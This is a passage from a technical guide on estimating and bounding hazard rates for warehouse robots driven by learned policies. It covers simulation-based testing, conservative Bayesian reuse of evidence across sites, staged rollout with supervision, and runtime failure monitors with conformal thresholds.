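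The calculation assumes that setting a tote down at full stretch is no harder than setting it on a bench, which is doubtful. If the robot lost its grip three times as often at full stretch, the hazard rate would be 20 per 100,000, ten times the original. The operator can measure how often the robot loses its grip in this position by testing it in a fenced-off area where a falling tote endangers nobody.

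Fan and colleagues' data allow a rough check of whether tasks with the same movement have similar hazards. OpenVLA, an older generalist policy, attempted ten versions of the bowl task 20 times each, all using the same basic movement. When the bowl stood on a stove, the robot succeeded every time without a violation. When the bowl stood next to a box of cookies, the robot succeeded 95% of the time but had a violation in 65% of attempts, compared with the 17% that someone would have predicted from the average of the other nine versions.

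Across those nine versions, failure and violation rates had a correlation of 0.93. Including the cookie-box version reduces it to 0.26. In at least 12 of that version's 13 attempts with a violation, the robot completed the task but moved another object, presumably the box. "Pick up and place" is therefore too broad a category for hazards. The category should also specify what the arm or the load could hit, which at a real site includes people.

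No published study appears to predict a robot's hazard rate on a new task from its record on other tasks and then check the prediction. The cookie-box comparison is about the closest evidence available, and it covers one policy in simulation. An estimate built from movements can help identify the dangerous step and decide what to test, but it can't replace a count of hazardous events on the new task.

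### Limiting the claim to a list of tasks

An operator can avoid much of the problem by claiming a hazard rate only for listed tasks. Each entry should give the exact instruction, the permitted objects and destinations, the policy version, and the exposure and events used to calculate the rate. For site A, an entry might give 4 drops in 200,000 carries for "take the tote to the bench", with closed totes of up to 12 kg. If the mix of listed tasks changes, the operator can reweight their rates in the same way as those for quiet and crowded aisles.

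The list is useful only if other instructions can't reach the policy. Warehouse software can send fixed commands, but people at home will want to use their own words. *Rephrase Before You Act* (2026) describes a program that rewrites each request before passing it to an unchanged policy. The program follows ten to twenty rules, which a language model derived from simulated attempts at eight tasks with many different phrasings. One rule is to never replace the word "coke" with "cola" or "soda". An operator could use a similar program to turn each request into a listed instruction, or to reject it.

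*CoBoVLA* (2026) separates language from movement inside the policy. Its first stage turns the instruction into discrete codes, and the controller receives only those codes. Different wordings that produce the same codes therefore have the same effect on the controller, and researchers can trace each failure to one stage. The first stage can still produce the wrong code, but an operator could test for that with thousands of sentences without moving the robot arm.

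Such tests should include requests that look similar but mean different things. *One Word, Different Action* (2026), a benchmark on real robots, checks whether the robot's decision stays the same when a request is paraphrased and changes when the task does. A program that matched every request to the nearest listed task would do well on paraphrases, but it might bring a knife to someone who asked for a fork.

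Even a few unlisted requests can undermine the claim. If 1 in 100 attempts comes from an unlisted request that was accepted, and nothing is known about the hazards of those tasks, they could add as many as 1,000 attempts with a hazardous event per 100,000, compared with 2 per 100,000 for the bench task. The operator should log every rejected request, and every accepted one with its original wording, so that someone can check for mistakes.

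Combinations of listed tasks need their own entries. In *LocoManiLab*, the policy SmolVLA did better than the policy PRTS on single-step tasks but worse on tasks that combined several steps. A combination can also create a hazard that neither task has alone. Taking a tote to a bench and clearing the bench may each be safe, but a robot that delivers the tote before clearing the bench could push another tote off the edge.

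## Using simulation for conditions not yet tested

Site F has a ramp, and no robot in the tote fleet has worked on one. Before sending a robot up it, the operator can build a simulated ramp and run the policy there thousands of times. These runs can suggest where the policy is likely to fail, but they don't count as exposure. To estimate a failure rate from them, the operator also needs some real trials.

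### How a simulated trial works

A simulated trial runs the robot's real policy in an artificial environment. The simulator sends the policy an image, the policy chooses a movement, and the simulator computes the result and renders the next image. This repeats until the task ends or time runs out.

A physics simulator calculates what happens from the shape, mass and friction of everything in the scene, so someone has to supply those properties. To copy a single tabletop, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues aligned the simulated arm and cameras with the real ones, imported a 3D scan of the background, and generated 3D models of about 120 objects from one photograph each (*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, 2025).

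A learned video model, often called a world model, needs less preparation for each new scene. It predicts the next images directly from the current image and the robot's planned movements. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a model made by training Google's video generator Veo 2 on recordings of robots. To create a new condition, the researchers changed a photograph from the overhead camera with an image editor, for example by adding a pink brush for the robot to pick up. Another version of Veo 2 then generated matching views for the other three cameras. An operator could start from a photograph of F's ramp in the same way.

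### Why a simulated failure rate isn't a measured one

More simulated trials reduce the uncertainty due to chance, but not the error from a simulator that behaves differently from the real world. A million simulated hours could therefore give a very narrow interval that doesn't contain the real failure rate.

Video models have particular trouble with failures because most of their training recordings show successes. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, give an example in which the gripper opened but the cup it was holding stayed in mid-air. A simulator with this fault might never record a dropped tote. They also tested six existing video models on successful and failed robot runs, and all six followed the robot's commanded movements less accurately in the failed runs.

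The way a simulator is set up can also bias the failure rate it produces. Badithela and colleagues adjusted the simulated lighting until the policy succeeded as often as possible. That is reasonable for their method, which later corrects for bias, but it makes the uncorrected success rate a poor forecast.

### Predictions compared with real trials

Choromanski and colleagues checked their video model against more than 1,600 real trials of a two-armed robot, covering eight versions of a generalist policy and five tasks. In familiar scenes, the model ranked the versions accurately. For unfamiliar scenes, they recreated the edited photographs with real objects. They put a coloured cloth on the table, added a small or large soft toy as a distraction, or gave the robot a new object to handle.

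For the strongest version of the policy, the model correctly predicted that the toys would affect its success rate least, the cloth more and the new object most. The model was less useful for comparing versions on new objects, because their success rates were all low and hard to tell apart. Its predicted success rates were also lower than the real ones. Each simulated run lasted only eight seconds, which might be long enough to pick up a tote but probably not to carry it up a ramp. Objects also sometimes appeared from nowhere while the gripper was touching something else.

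Tu and colleagues built a video model, HF-WM, to predict failures better. They took the movements from successful runs and altered them, for example by making the gripper reopen after a grasp. They then rewarded the model for videos that followed the altered movements and looked physically plausible. They tested HF-WM on six generalist policies from RoboArena, the multi-university comparison, using the same 90 sessions for each policy, for a total of 540 results. The language model GPT-5 judged success in the generated videos. The predicted success rates had a correlation of 0.983 with the real ones and were off by 2.4 percentage points on average.

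This was easier than forecasting for a new site because HF-WM received the policy's full sequence of movements from each session, which the policy had presumably chosen while receiving real camera images. No such sequence exists for a ramp that no robot has climbed. An accurate total can also hide errors in individual sessions, since wrongly predicted failures cancel out missed ones.

X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) tests a physics simulator by running one policy, trained only on real data, on eight real tasks and simulated copies of them. The engineers had tuned the simulated arm until it followed recorded movements to within millimetres. Across five general tasks, the simulated and real success rates had a correlation of 0.96. Adding three tasks that need precision reduced it to 0.74. The report's headline figure of 0.84 is for a score that gives credit for partial progress.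 On the task of putting a pair of glasses on a shelf, the policy succeeded in 70% of real attempts and no simulated ones. In the simulator, the legs of the glasses could fold after a failed placement, leaving the policy in a situation it couldn't handle.

| Simulator | What the comparison varied | Correlation with real success | Error in the success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo | Four kinds of change, one policy | 0.86 | Predictions too low |
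| HF-WM | Six policies, same sessions | 0.983 | 2.4 points on average |
| X2Real | Five general tasks, one policy | 0.96 | 20 points on one task |
| X2Real | All eight tasks, one policy | 0.74 | 70 points on one task |

The tote fleet's operator has one policy and wants to know how it will perform in new conditions, so the Veo and X2Real comparisons are more relevant than the HF-WM one. Those two are also less encouraging, and each covers only a few conditions or tasks.

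A policy can behave differently in simulation and reality even when its success rates are similar. In *X2Real*'s spoon task, the policy succeeded in 100% of real attempts and 80% of simulated ones. But the real robot picked up the spoon on its first try, while the simulated robot needed repeated tries in nearly every run, including about ten in one run. If each try carried a risk of knocking something over, the simulated hazard rate could be wrong by far more than the success rate.

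### A correct ranking with the wrong rates

Correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, so it can be nearly perfect even if every prediction is much too low. Suppose the tote fleet's operator tests four new releases of the policy on a simulated ramp and on a real one, again with invented data:

| Release | Real missed grasps | Simulated missed grasps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0% | 1.1% |
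| 3 | 6.0% | 1.4% |
| 4 | 9.0% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 12.0% | 2.9% |

The simulated and real rates have a correlation of 0.994, higher than HF-WM's, and they rank the four releases in the same order. But the simulated rates are about a quarter of the real ones. If the operator could accept at most 3% missed grasps, all four releases would pass in simulation but fail in reality.

Another common measure, the mean maximum rank violation, has the same limitation. For each policy, it takes the largest difference in real success rate between that policy and any other that the simulator ranked in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these differences. It would be zero for the four releases. Yang, Eppner and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, therefore list the gap between real and simulated success rates as a separate measure. They also suggest calculating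 the probability that the real success rate is above a required level, given the simulated rate, but leave this to future experiments.

Multiplying a simulator's failure rates by a standard factor can't correct them, because the direction of the error varies. Veo and X2Real predicted too many failures, while a video model that leaves dropped cups in the air would predict too few.

### Forecasts from edited images

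An operator who only wants to decide which conditions to test first may not need to simulate any movement. Predictive red teaming, the method of Majumdar and colleagues mentioned earlier, predicts the drop in performance from how unfamiliar edited images are to the policy. An image-editing model makes four versions of each image from a written request, such as adding a person near the table, and a second model picks the best or rejects them all. The method uses about 100 edited images for each condition, all showing the start of a task.

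The predicted ranking of twelve changed conditions correlated with the real ranking at 0.8 for one policy and 0.7 for the other. These correlations are high enough to guide testing, although the image edits were imperfect. For example, changing the lighting in a picture did not change the shadows, and an added object could have different shapes in the views from two cameras.

Majumdar and colleagues also used the forecasts to choose new training data. They collected about an hour of demonstrations in each of the three conditions with the worst predicted performance, then retrained one policy. Its success rate rose by a factor of two to seven in those conditions, and by a factor of two to five under other lighting and backgrounds where they had collected no new data. An operator who did this would need to measure the retrained policy's failure rates again.

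### Correcting the simulated average with real trials

Badithela and colleagues combine many simulated trials with a few real ones through prediction-powered inference, a general method for correcting a large set of predictions with a small set of measurements. The operator draws up a list of M conditions, simulates them all, and picks n of them at random to repeat on a real robot. Let fᵢ be the simulated result in condition i and Yᵢ the real one, each equal to 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The estimated failure rate is

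(1/M) Σ fᵢ + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ)

The first sum covers all M simulated trials, and the second covers only the n pairs. The second term measures the simulator's average error and removes it, so a poor simulator makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

Suppose the tote fleet's operator simulates 1,000 trips up the ramp and the robot loses its grip in 5% of them. The operator repeats 100 of the trips on a real ramp in a fenced-off area. The real robot loses its grip in 12 of these trips, while the simulated robot lost it in 4 of them. The corrected estimate is 5% + (12% − 4%), or 13%.

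If the four simulated losses were all among the 12 real ones, the standard error is about 2.8 percentage points, compared with 3.2 from the real trials alone. Adding the simulation to the 100 real trials therefore gives about the same precision as 136 real trials without it.

Badithela and colleagues calculate the confidence interval with a method based on betting. A hypothetical gambler bets against a proposed value of the average as the results come in. If the value is correct, the bets are fair, so the gambler has at most a 10% chance of ever multiplying the stake by ten. The 90% interval excludes the values for which the gambler would have reached that multiple. It is valid for any number of trials and needs only scores with a known minimum and maximum. *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) adapts the idea to give intervals that stay valid whenever the operator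 decides to stop testing, but demonstrates it only on synthetic data.

Badithela and colleagues tested how well two policies handled different objects on a real arm, using 60 paired trials for each. Adding simulation saved over 25% of the real trials for a policy trained on one task and over 20% for a version of π0. Real and simulated scores correlated at about 0.7 for the first policy and 0.6 for the second. The benefit of more simulation was limited because uncertainty in the correction restricts how narrow the interval can get. For π0, 500 extra simulated trials gave almost all the benefit.

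The guarantee also requires the real trials to be a random sample of the conditions in the simulated average. Badithela and colleagues could only approximate this, because most of their simulated objects came from a separate online collection. In the main π0 test, the average simulated score was 0.82 for the paired objects and 0.77 for the others. The correction was tiny, so the combined estimate comes to about 0.78, while the real trials alone averaged 0.825. The difference could be due to chance, or the other objects could have been harder. For site F, the simulated trials should follow F's expected mix of conditions.

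The real trials also have to include the new condition. A correction measured in site A's flat aisles would reflect the simulator's error on flat floors. Applying it to site F's ramp would assume the error is the same there, which carries the same risks as transferring a failure rate.

### Why rare events save less

In a second π0 test, Badithela and colleagues used only easier starting positions, and the average real score was 0.983. Simulation did not reduce the number of real trials needed in this test. The correlation between real and simulated scores was −0.05, and the differences between them had twice the variance of the real scores.

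Paired correction saves trials only when the differences between simulated and real results vary less than the real results do. For a rare event, the variance of the real results is roughly the event's rate, and the variance of the differences is roughly the share of trials in which the simulated and real results differ. The simulator therefore has to be wrong less often than the event occurs.

Site A's crowded aisles had two drops in 1,000 hours. A simulator that reproduced one in the right hour, missed the other and added a false one would have the right overall drop rate. But it would be wrong in two of those hours, so it would save no real testing. If the robot failed in 12% of trials, one false failure in 1,000 trials would hardly matter.

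There may also be no real events to estimate the correction from. If robots worked on F's ramp for 300 hours without a drop, the 95% upper bound on the drop rate would be about 10 per 1,000 hours. Without further assumptions, simulation can't lower that bound much, because any drops that do occur on the ramp could all be of a kind that the simulator never produces.

Simulation is more useful for finding hazards than for measuring how often they occur. Choromanski and colleagues generated scenes with a hazard and an ambiguous instruction, then ran the strongest version of their policy in the video model. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to quickly grab a red block, and closed a laptop with scissors inside when told to close it. Both behaviours also occurred when the researchers recreated the scenes with real props. An operator could use such a result to change the robot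 or its instructions before anyone is hurt, but not to calculate a hazard rate, because the researchers chose the scenes for being dangerous.

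## Deciding how much testing a new site needs

Simulation may reveal how a robot could hurt someone at site F, but the operator still needs real hours there to support a claim that the hazard rate is low. By the classical calculation, the operator needs about 30,000 hours without a contact to show with 95% confidence that robots touch a person less than once in 10,000 hours. The operator may also have a long record at another site and good engineering reasons to expect few contacts. Conservative Bayesian inference is a way to count both as evidence without overstating them.

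### The worst prior that fits the beliefs

As the first section mentioned, this method uses the most pessimistic prior that fits a few defensible beliefs. Zhao and colleagues start with one site and one main belief, which is that the failure rate meets a demanding target ε with probability θ. The assessor wants to claim that the rate is below a less demanding limit p. After t hours without a failure, the worst prior puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p. A rate far above p would do less damage to the claim, because failure-free hours would soon rule it out. The confidence in the claim is then

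C = θe^(−εt) / [θe^(−εt) + (1 − θ)e^(−pt)]

Suppose the failure is a robot touching a person, the target is 1 contact in a million hours, the limit is 1 in 10,000 hours, and θ is 0.9. Confidence reaches 95% after about 7,550 hours without a contact, a quarter of the classical requirement. With θ at 0.1, it would take about 51,900 hours. No amount of testing can support a claim stricter than the target, because the assessor has stated no belief about lower rates.

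The saving depends on θ, so the evidence for θ has to exist before the test. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing θ on a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify by conventional methods. For a robot, this could be a laser scanner that cuts the power when someone comes too close, whatever the learned policy is doing.

The assessor's real beliefs are the stated constraints, not the worst prior, and different claims have different worst priors (Salako and Muhammad, 2025, *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*). An analyst who reuses a prior from another claim may therefore get an answer that is too optimistic.

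### Adding a second site

For a second site, Zhao and colleagues add the belief that its failure rate is no higher than the first site's, with probability φ. If φ is greater than 1 − θ, the worst prior has three possibilities:

| Possibility | Rate at the first site | Rate at the second site | Prior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sites good | ε | ε | φ + θ − 1 |
| Both sites bad | Just above p | Just above p | 1 − θ |
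| Only the first site good | Almost zero | Just above p | 1 − φ |

If φ is 1 − θ or less, the guaranteed confidence is zero. Otherwise, after a failure-free hours at the first site and b at the second, the confidence that the second site's rate is below p is

C = G / [G + (1 − θ)e^(−p(a+b)) + (1 − φ)e^(−pb)], where G = (φ + θ − 1)e^(−ε(a+b))

Each term is the prior probability of one possibility multiplied by the chance that it would produce the failure-free record. The last term omits the first site's hours because a failure rate near zero would almost always produce a failure-free record there.

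Zhao and colleagues apply this to driverless cars. The claim is that a car causes no more deaths per mile than the average American driver, the target is a rate 100 times lower, and θ is 0.9. City A needs 69 million miles without a death, compared with 275 million in the classical calculation. City B then needs none if φ is 1, about 19 million if φ is 0.99, and about 170 million if φ is 0.8. (For the last case, the formula gives 177 million.)

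The robot example has the same hundredfold gap between target and claim, so it shows the same pattern. The table gives the contact-free hours needed at the second site for 95% confidence.

| Confidence φ that the second site is no worse | No hours at the first site | 7,550 hours | 100,000 hours | 1,000,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,550 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 8,620 | 2,060 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 12,200 | 7,890 | 2,130 | 11,200 |
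| 0.8 | 21,200 | 19,300 | 18,100 | 27,200 |

### When the old site's record doesn't help

With φ at 0.8, the second site needs 19,300 hours even after 7,550 clean hours at the first. If the assessor ignored the first site and had 90% confidence that the second met the target, the second would need only 7,550. The two-site calculation requires more because it includes no direct belief about the second site and guarantees only φ + θ − 1, or 70%, confidence that it meets the target. Clean hours at the first site reduce the probability that both sites are bad from 10% to 5%, but the probability that only the first is good rises from 20% to 21%. Only hours at the second site can reduce that doubt. In this example, the two-site calculation requires fewer hours at the second site than starting afresh only if φ is above about 0.95.

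If the 90% belief holds at both sites, for instance because it rests on the same laser scanner, the assessor should say so. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement & Statistical Evidence*, give formulas for this case. After 7,550 hours at the first site, the requirement falls from 2,060 to 1,190 hours with φ at 0.99, and from 19,300 to 8,810 hours with φ at 0.8. The last figure is still above 7,550. This is because the stated beliefs allow for the possibility that the robot meets the target at the second site but fails almost constantly at the first. The failure-free record at the first site rules out that possibility, which removes some of the support for the second site.

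More hours at the first site can also raise the number of hours required at the second. With φ at 0.8, the requirement is lowest, at about 17,600 hours, when the first site has 39,000 clean hours. After that, every 100 clean hours added at the first site raise the requirement by about one hour. A site that exactly met the target would have only a 37% chance of completing a million hours without a contact, so such a record suggests that the first site is even better than the target. Under the worst prior, the first site can be that good only if the second site is bad.

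Experience would rarely support the idea that an excellent first site makes the second one worse. Salako and colleagues expect readers to object to this idea, but point out that none of the stated beliefs rules it out. If the worst prior is absurd, they advise assessors to check for a mistake or for evidence they have not yet stated as a belief. It would be wrong to choose beliefs because they give the best result.

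### Where confidence in "no worse" could come from

One argument for φ is that the robot will spend less time in the worse conditions at the new site. If each condition has the same failure rate at both sites, the overall rate at the new site must then be lower. The remaining doubt, 1 − φ, covers unrecorded differences and mistakes about which conditions are worse. Salako and colleagues use the same reasoning for stress tests, in which engineers make difficult demands more common than they will be in service.

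*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. Adverse scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, and the paper uses these percentages to motivate a φ of 0.9. They make the claim plausible, but the choice of 0.9 is a judgement. The paper also estimates that 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. That estimate is doubtful because the paper gives a worst-case confidence of about 0.90 for 1,000 winter and 200 summer scenarios, but a prior that satisfies all its stated beliefs gives 0.85.

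This argument does not work for site F, because its aisles will be crowded more often than A's. The operator can instead compare the two sites' quiet aisles and crowded aisles separately. Suppose that no robot at A has touched anyone, that θ is 0.9 for each type of aisle, and that φ is 0.95. A's 9,000 quiet hours then reduce the requirement for F's quiet aisles from 12,200 hours to 7,200, but its 1,000 crowded hours reduce the requirement for F's crowded aisles only to 11,600.

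Past experience could also support φ, but under the equal-plausibility prior, an operator would need to have opened 98 sites, none worse than the site it was compared with, to reach 0.99. Confirming that none was worse is hard when hazardous events are rare. A φ of 0.99 therefore needs a structural reason. Salako and colleagues give the example of adding an independent safety monitor to an existing system, so that the new system should fail only in situations where the old one would have failed too. Even then, some doubt remains, because added safety equipment has occasionally made systems worse.

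### Using the theorem for a new policy version

The formula also applies when the software changes but the site doesn't. The old version's record takes the place of the first site's, and φ is the confidence that the new version is no worse. This confidence may be hard to justify for a retrained policy, because retraining can change the robot's behaviour in every condition. Zhao and colleagues warn that a long trend of improvement doesn't mean that every update is an improvement, and current safety depends on the latest update.

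If an operator changes the site and the version together, and is 95% confident that each change alone makes failures no more likely, it can count on only 90% confidence that the combination is no worse. With 7,550 failure-free hours on the old version at the old site, the required hours rise from 7,890 to 12,700. It is better to open a new site with a version that already has a record elsewhere.

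### After a failure

The two-site formula assumes that neither site has had a failure. It can't be used for site A's dropped totes, since A has had four. For a single site, Zhao and colleagues have a formula that allows failures, and it is severe. For the robot example, with k contacts and a lowest believable rate of λ₀, the hours needed for 95% confidence are approximately

t = [k ln(p/λ₀) + 0.75] / p

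If λ₀ is 1 contact in a billion hours, a single contact raises the total requirement from 7,550 hours to about 122,600. Under the equal-plausibility prior, the requirement would rise from 30,000 hours to 47,400. The conservative figure is higher because the worst prior now assumes that, if the site is good, its rate is λ₀. A contact at a good site would then be almost impossible, so observing one is strong evidence that the site is bad. If the assessor allows λ₀ to be zero, no amount of further testing after a contact restores confidence.

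Engineers usually fix a safety-critical system after a failure and assess it again. Salako and colleagues warn that the new assessment may be too optimistic if engineers ignore what the fault implies about their original assumptions. If a robot touches someone despite a verified laser scanner, the operator can't just keep θ at 0.9 and restart the test period.

### What the logs need to record

Missing details in the logs can make a conservative calculation too optimistic. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor that either allows a car's planned movement or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. They compare assessors who know which kind of failure occurred with assessors who know only the total number of failures.

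With no failures, all the assessors need the same amount of testing. After one failure, the amounts differ greatly. In one case, an assessor who knows the type of failure needs about 1,000 times as many further failure-free decisions as one who doesn't. If that assessor also has no separate lower limit for each type of failure, confidence never recovers. A good monitor might almost never make this particular mistake, so seeing it counts heavily against the monitor. An assessor who knows only the total can't take this into account. When the type is unknown, Salako and Muhammad recommend repeating the calculation for every possible combination of types and using the lowest confidence.

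When a supervisor stops a robot near a person during testing, the log shows no contact, but there might have been one without the stop. Someone has to reconstruct what the robot would have done, using the recorded images and positions or a simulator. That reconstruction is uncertain, and Salako and Muhammad's calculations don't allow for cases wrongly labelled as contact or no contact. The cautious choice is to count a doubtful case as a contact.

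A site may also record no failures because conditions were easy for a long time, such as during months of light traffic before a busy season. The formulas don't account for this, because they assume that failures are independent. Salako and Muhammad find that if there is any doubt about independence, a longer failure-free run at first raises the worst-case confidence but eventually lowers it. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, add that testing is futile if the assessor's initial confidence is too low, because even good results will eventually reduce that confidence. The operator should therefore spread the test hours over shifts and seasons.

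### A staged start at site F

The operator can start running robots before proving a lifetime contact rate. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes a similar approach for aircraft. The manufacturer first justifies only about six months of flying by a small fleet, then uses that record to justify the next six months with a larger fleet.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate how much further operation each step can allow. They start with the probability that the system has no faults that could cause an accident, and again use the worst prior consistent with it. Their confidence horizon is the amount of future operation that the system has a chosen probability of completing without an accident. When the chosen probability is 95%, the horizon is a fifth as long as the accident-free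 operation so far if the initial probability of no such faults is 50%, equally long if it is 82%, and three times as long if it is 90%. Assuming a very low accident rate instead of no faults gives almost the same horizon, as long as that rate adds little risk over the period in question.

For F's quiet aisles, a θ of 0.9 and a φ of 0.95 guarantee 85% confidence that the contact rate meets the target of 1 in a million hours. That is enough for the operator to double the clean hours at each stage, with at least 95% confidence of completing each stage after the first without a contact. A possible plan, with robots working ten hours a day, is:

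| Stage | Robots | Supervision | Clean hours so far | Hours allowed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | One person with a stop button beside each robot | 0 | 500 | 25 |
| 2 | 5 | One person for each robot | 500 | 500 | 10 |
| 3 | 5 | One person for the whole group | 1,000 | 1,000 | 20 |
| 4 | 10 | Remote, with every stop reviewed | 2,000 | 2,000 | 20 |
| 5 | 10 | Normal | 4,000 | 4,000 | 40 |

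During stage 5 the record passes the 7,200 hours needed to claim a rate below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. The claim would cover only quiet aisles. Crowded aisles and the ramp each need their own stages and their own count of hours. For the ramp, the operator has no record from A to use.

The first stage needs the closest supervision because it starts with no record of hours without a contact. Strigini (2025) shows that a small chance of a high accident rate can account for most of the early risk. If 90% of new airliner models have at most one accident in 10 million flights, but 10% have one in 100, a passenger on a new model faces a risk of about one in 1,000. If the 15% doubt about F's quiet aisles meant a 15% chance of one contact per 100 hours, the average rate would be 1.5 contacts per 1,000 hours. After 500 hours without a contact, it would fall to about one per 78,000 hours. The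 first stage is therefore good at exposing a very dangerous robot, but it would probably miss one that touches someone every 10,000 hours.

The 95% applies to each stage only if the earlier stages had no contacts. At the start, the chance of at least one contact over the full 8,000 hours could be nearly 16%. An operator who finds that too high needs stronger evidence before starting, or equipment that makes a contact harmless.

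Safeguards should protect people without changing what the robots do. If robots run at half speed during the test, the results may be a poor guide to full-speed operation. Adding robots also uses up the allowed hours sooner. Bishop and colleagues simulate a fleet of five vehicles that runs for two years and then grows by ten vehicles a month. When the growth begins, the confidence horizon falls to 10 months. Adding only three vehicles a month for the first year keeps it above 15 months.

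The operator should write down the stopping rules before testing starts. A contact, or a supervisor's stop that probably prevented one, ends the stage and cancels the confidence built up so far. A new policy version also pauses the count until the operator has justified a φ for the update.

Dropped totes can give an earlier warning that the comparison with A was wrong. If F's quiet aisles are like A's, the chance of two or more drops in the first 500 hours is only about 1.5%, even allowing for uncertainty in A's record. Two drops in that time should therefore halt the expansion while someone looks for a difference between the sites.

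A falling number of interventions is a poor reason to move to the next stage. Zhao and colleagues point out that human safety drivers sometimes take over needlessly and sometimes miss real danger, and that their alertness and trust change as the system improves. Supervisors at F may press the stop button less often because the robots have become safer, or because they have stopped watching closely. Using the number of interventions as a target would also give supervisors a reason not to press the button.

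## Recognising that a robot has left the covered conditions

A contact rate for F's quiet aisles applies only while a robot is working in a quiet aisle. In normal operation nobody stands beside each robot, so a runtime monitor has to detect when the robot leaves one. The monitor can compare sensor readings with stated limits, detect inputs unlike any the policy has received before, or check the policy's behaviour for signs that it is about to fail.

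### Checks of stated limits

A limit check compares a reading with a set limit. On the tote robots, a tilt sensor, a light meter and a laser scanner can measure slope and light and detect nearby people several times a second, and the inventory record gives the load before the robot lifts a tote. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) presents a similar check for a self-parking car, with ranges for light, rain, fog and speed. The program combines the current readings into a running estimate of how likely the car is to detect obstacles correctly.

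The tote robots should check the covered ranges as well as the ODD, so that they stop at a 5% ramp. They should also stop in any combination of conditions missing from the logs, such as dim light in a crowded aisle if the aisles were quiet during all the logged hours of dim light.

Limit checks are simple enough for engineers to verify, but they miss anything that no sensor measures, such as reflective vests. Limits that a program learns from data also need a human check. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance refine their limits from simulated drives, and two of the printed rules conflict. A car at 60 km/h in light rain is inside its domain under one rule and outside it under the other.

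### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

An unfamiliar-input detector, usually called an out-of-distribution detector, needs no list of conditions. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, review dozens of designs, many of which use one of these measures:

- Distance: like predictive red teaming, the detector measures how far an image's embedding is from those of familiar images.
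- Density: the detector fits a probability distribution to the training data and flags inputs from regions where data are sparse.
- Disagreement: engineers train several models on the same data. The models tend to agree on inputs like the training data and to differ on others.

In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) use a method that is related to the disagreement method but needs less computation. They give one small network random, fixed weights and train a second to copy its output on images from successful runs. The copying error is larger for images less like the training images, so it measures how unfamiliar an image is.

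Hodge and colleagues use traffic signs to show what such detectors can miss. A car built for Europe might encounter a Chinese sign, which is outside its ODD, or a rare European sign that appeared in few training images. A detector could flag both, but would be unlikely to flag a common sign that the model failed to learn.

### Predictors of failure

A failure predictor monitors the actions a policy is planning. Many learned policies plan a short sequence of movements, carry out the first few, and then plan again. Agia compares successive plans where they overlap in time and raises an alarm when the accumulated differences grow too large. A robot can also fail while its plans stay consistent, for instance by putting an object in the wrong place, so Agia adds a vision-language model that assesses from the video so far whether the robot is making progress. The model tested on the real robot,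 GPT-4o, took 14 seconds on average to answer, which is fast enough to catch a stalled robot but too slow to catch a slipping tote.

Römer and colleagues instead sample many possible plans from the policy at the same moment. Plans that fall into a few tight groups, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, are normal. Widely scattered plans suggest that the policy's output is uncertain. Their monitor raises an alarm only if the plans are scattered and the images are unfamiliar.

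The monitor was tested on a simulated arm that pushes two blocks into boxes of matching colours. Changing the block sizes and box positions cut the policy's success rate from 89% to 57%. Across 400 runs in ordinary and changed conditions, the monitor caught 75% of failures and left 57% of successes unflagged. Its balanced accuracy, the average of those two rates, was 66%, compared with 50% for guessing. About half of its alarms were false.

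Correct alarms came on average at about step 24, which is 32% of the way through the longest permitted run of 75 steps. That leaves up to 51 steps to intervene, but the useful warning time may be shorter, because Römer and colleagues didn't compare when the alarms came with when the robot made its mistakes.

| Test | Monitor | Failures caught | Successes left unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated sorting | Römer and colleagues' combined monitor | 75% | 57% |
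| Simulated sorting | Consistency of plans | 9% | 86% |
| Average of five tasks | Römer and colleagues' combined monitor | 92% | 65% |
| Simulated box closing, changed conditions | Consistency of plans | 99% | 93% |
| Simulated box closing, changed conditions | Distance in the policy's image features | 100% | 0% |
| Pushing a real chair, 20 runs | Consistency of plans with GPT-4o | 100% | 90% |

The consistency monitor caught nearly every failure in Agia's box-closing test but few in sorting. Römer and colleagues explain that a policy with several good ways to do a task changes its plan when it commits to one. The sorting figures come from summing the differences over a recent window. Römer and colleagues also tried Agia's method of summing over the whole run, and found that it can improve accuracy but raises alarms much later. They conclude that this method recognises failures mainly because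 failed runs last longer and so build up higher totals.

The results may slightly overstate the combined monitor's performance, because Römer and colleagues chose its window length and threshold type using results from the same five tasks.

### Setting a threshold with conformal prediction

Most of these monitors produce a score, and someone has to decide how high it must be to trigger an alarm. Conformal prediction sets this threshold from successful runs alone, which is convenient because failures can be dangerous to collect:

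1. Collect M successful runs in ordinary conditions.
2. Record the monitor's highest score in each run.
3. Choose an acceptable false-alarm rate per run, δ.
4. Sort the M scores and set the threshold at the kth smallest, where k is (M + 1)(1 − δ) rounded up.

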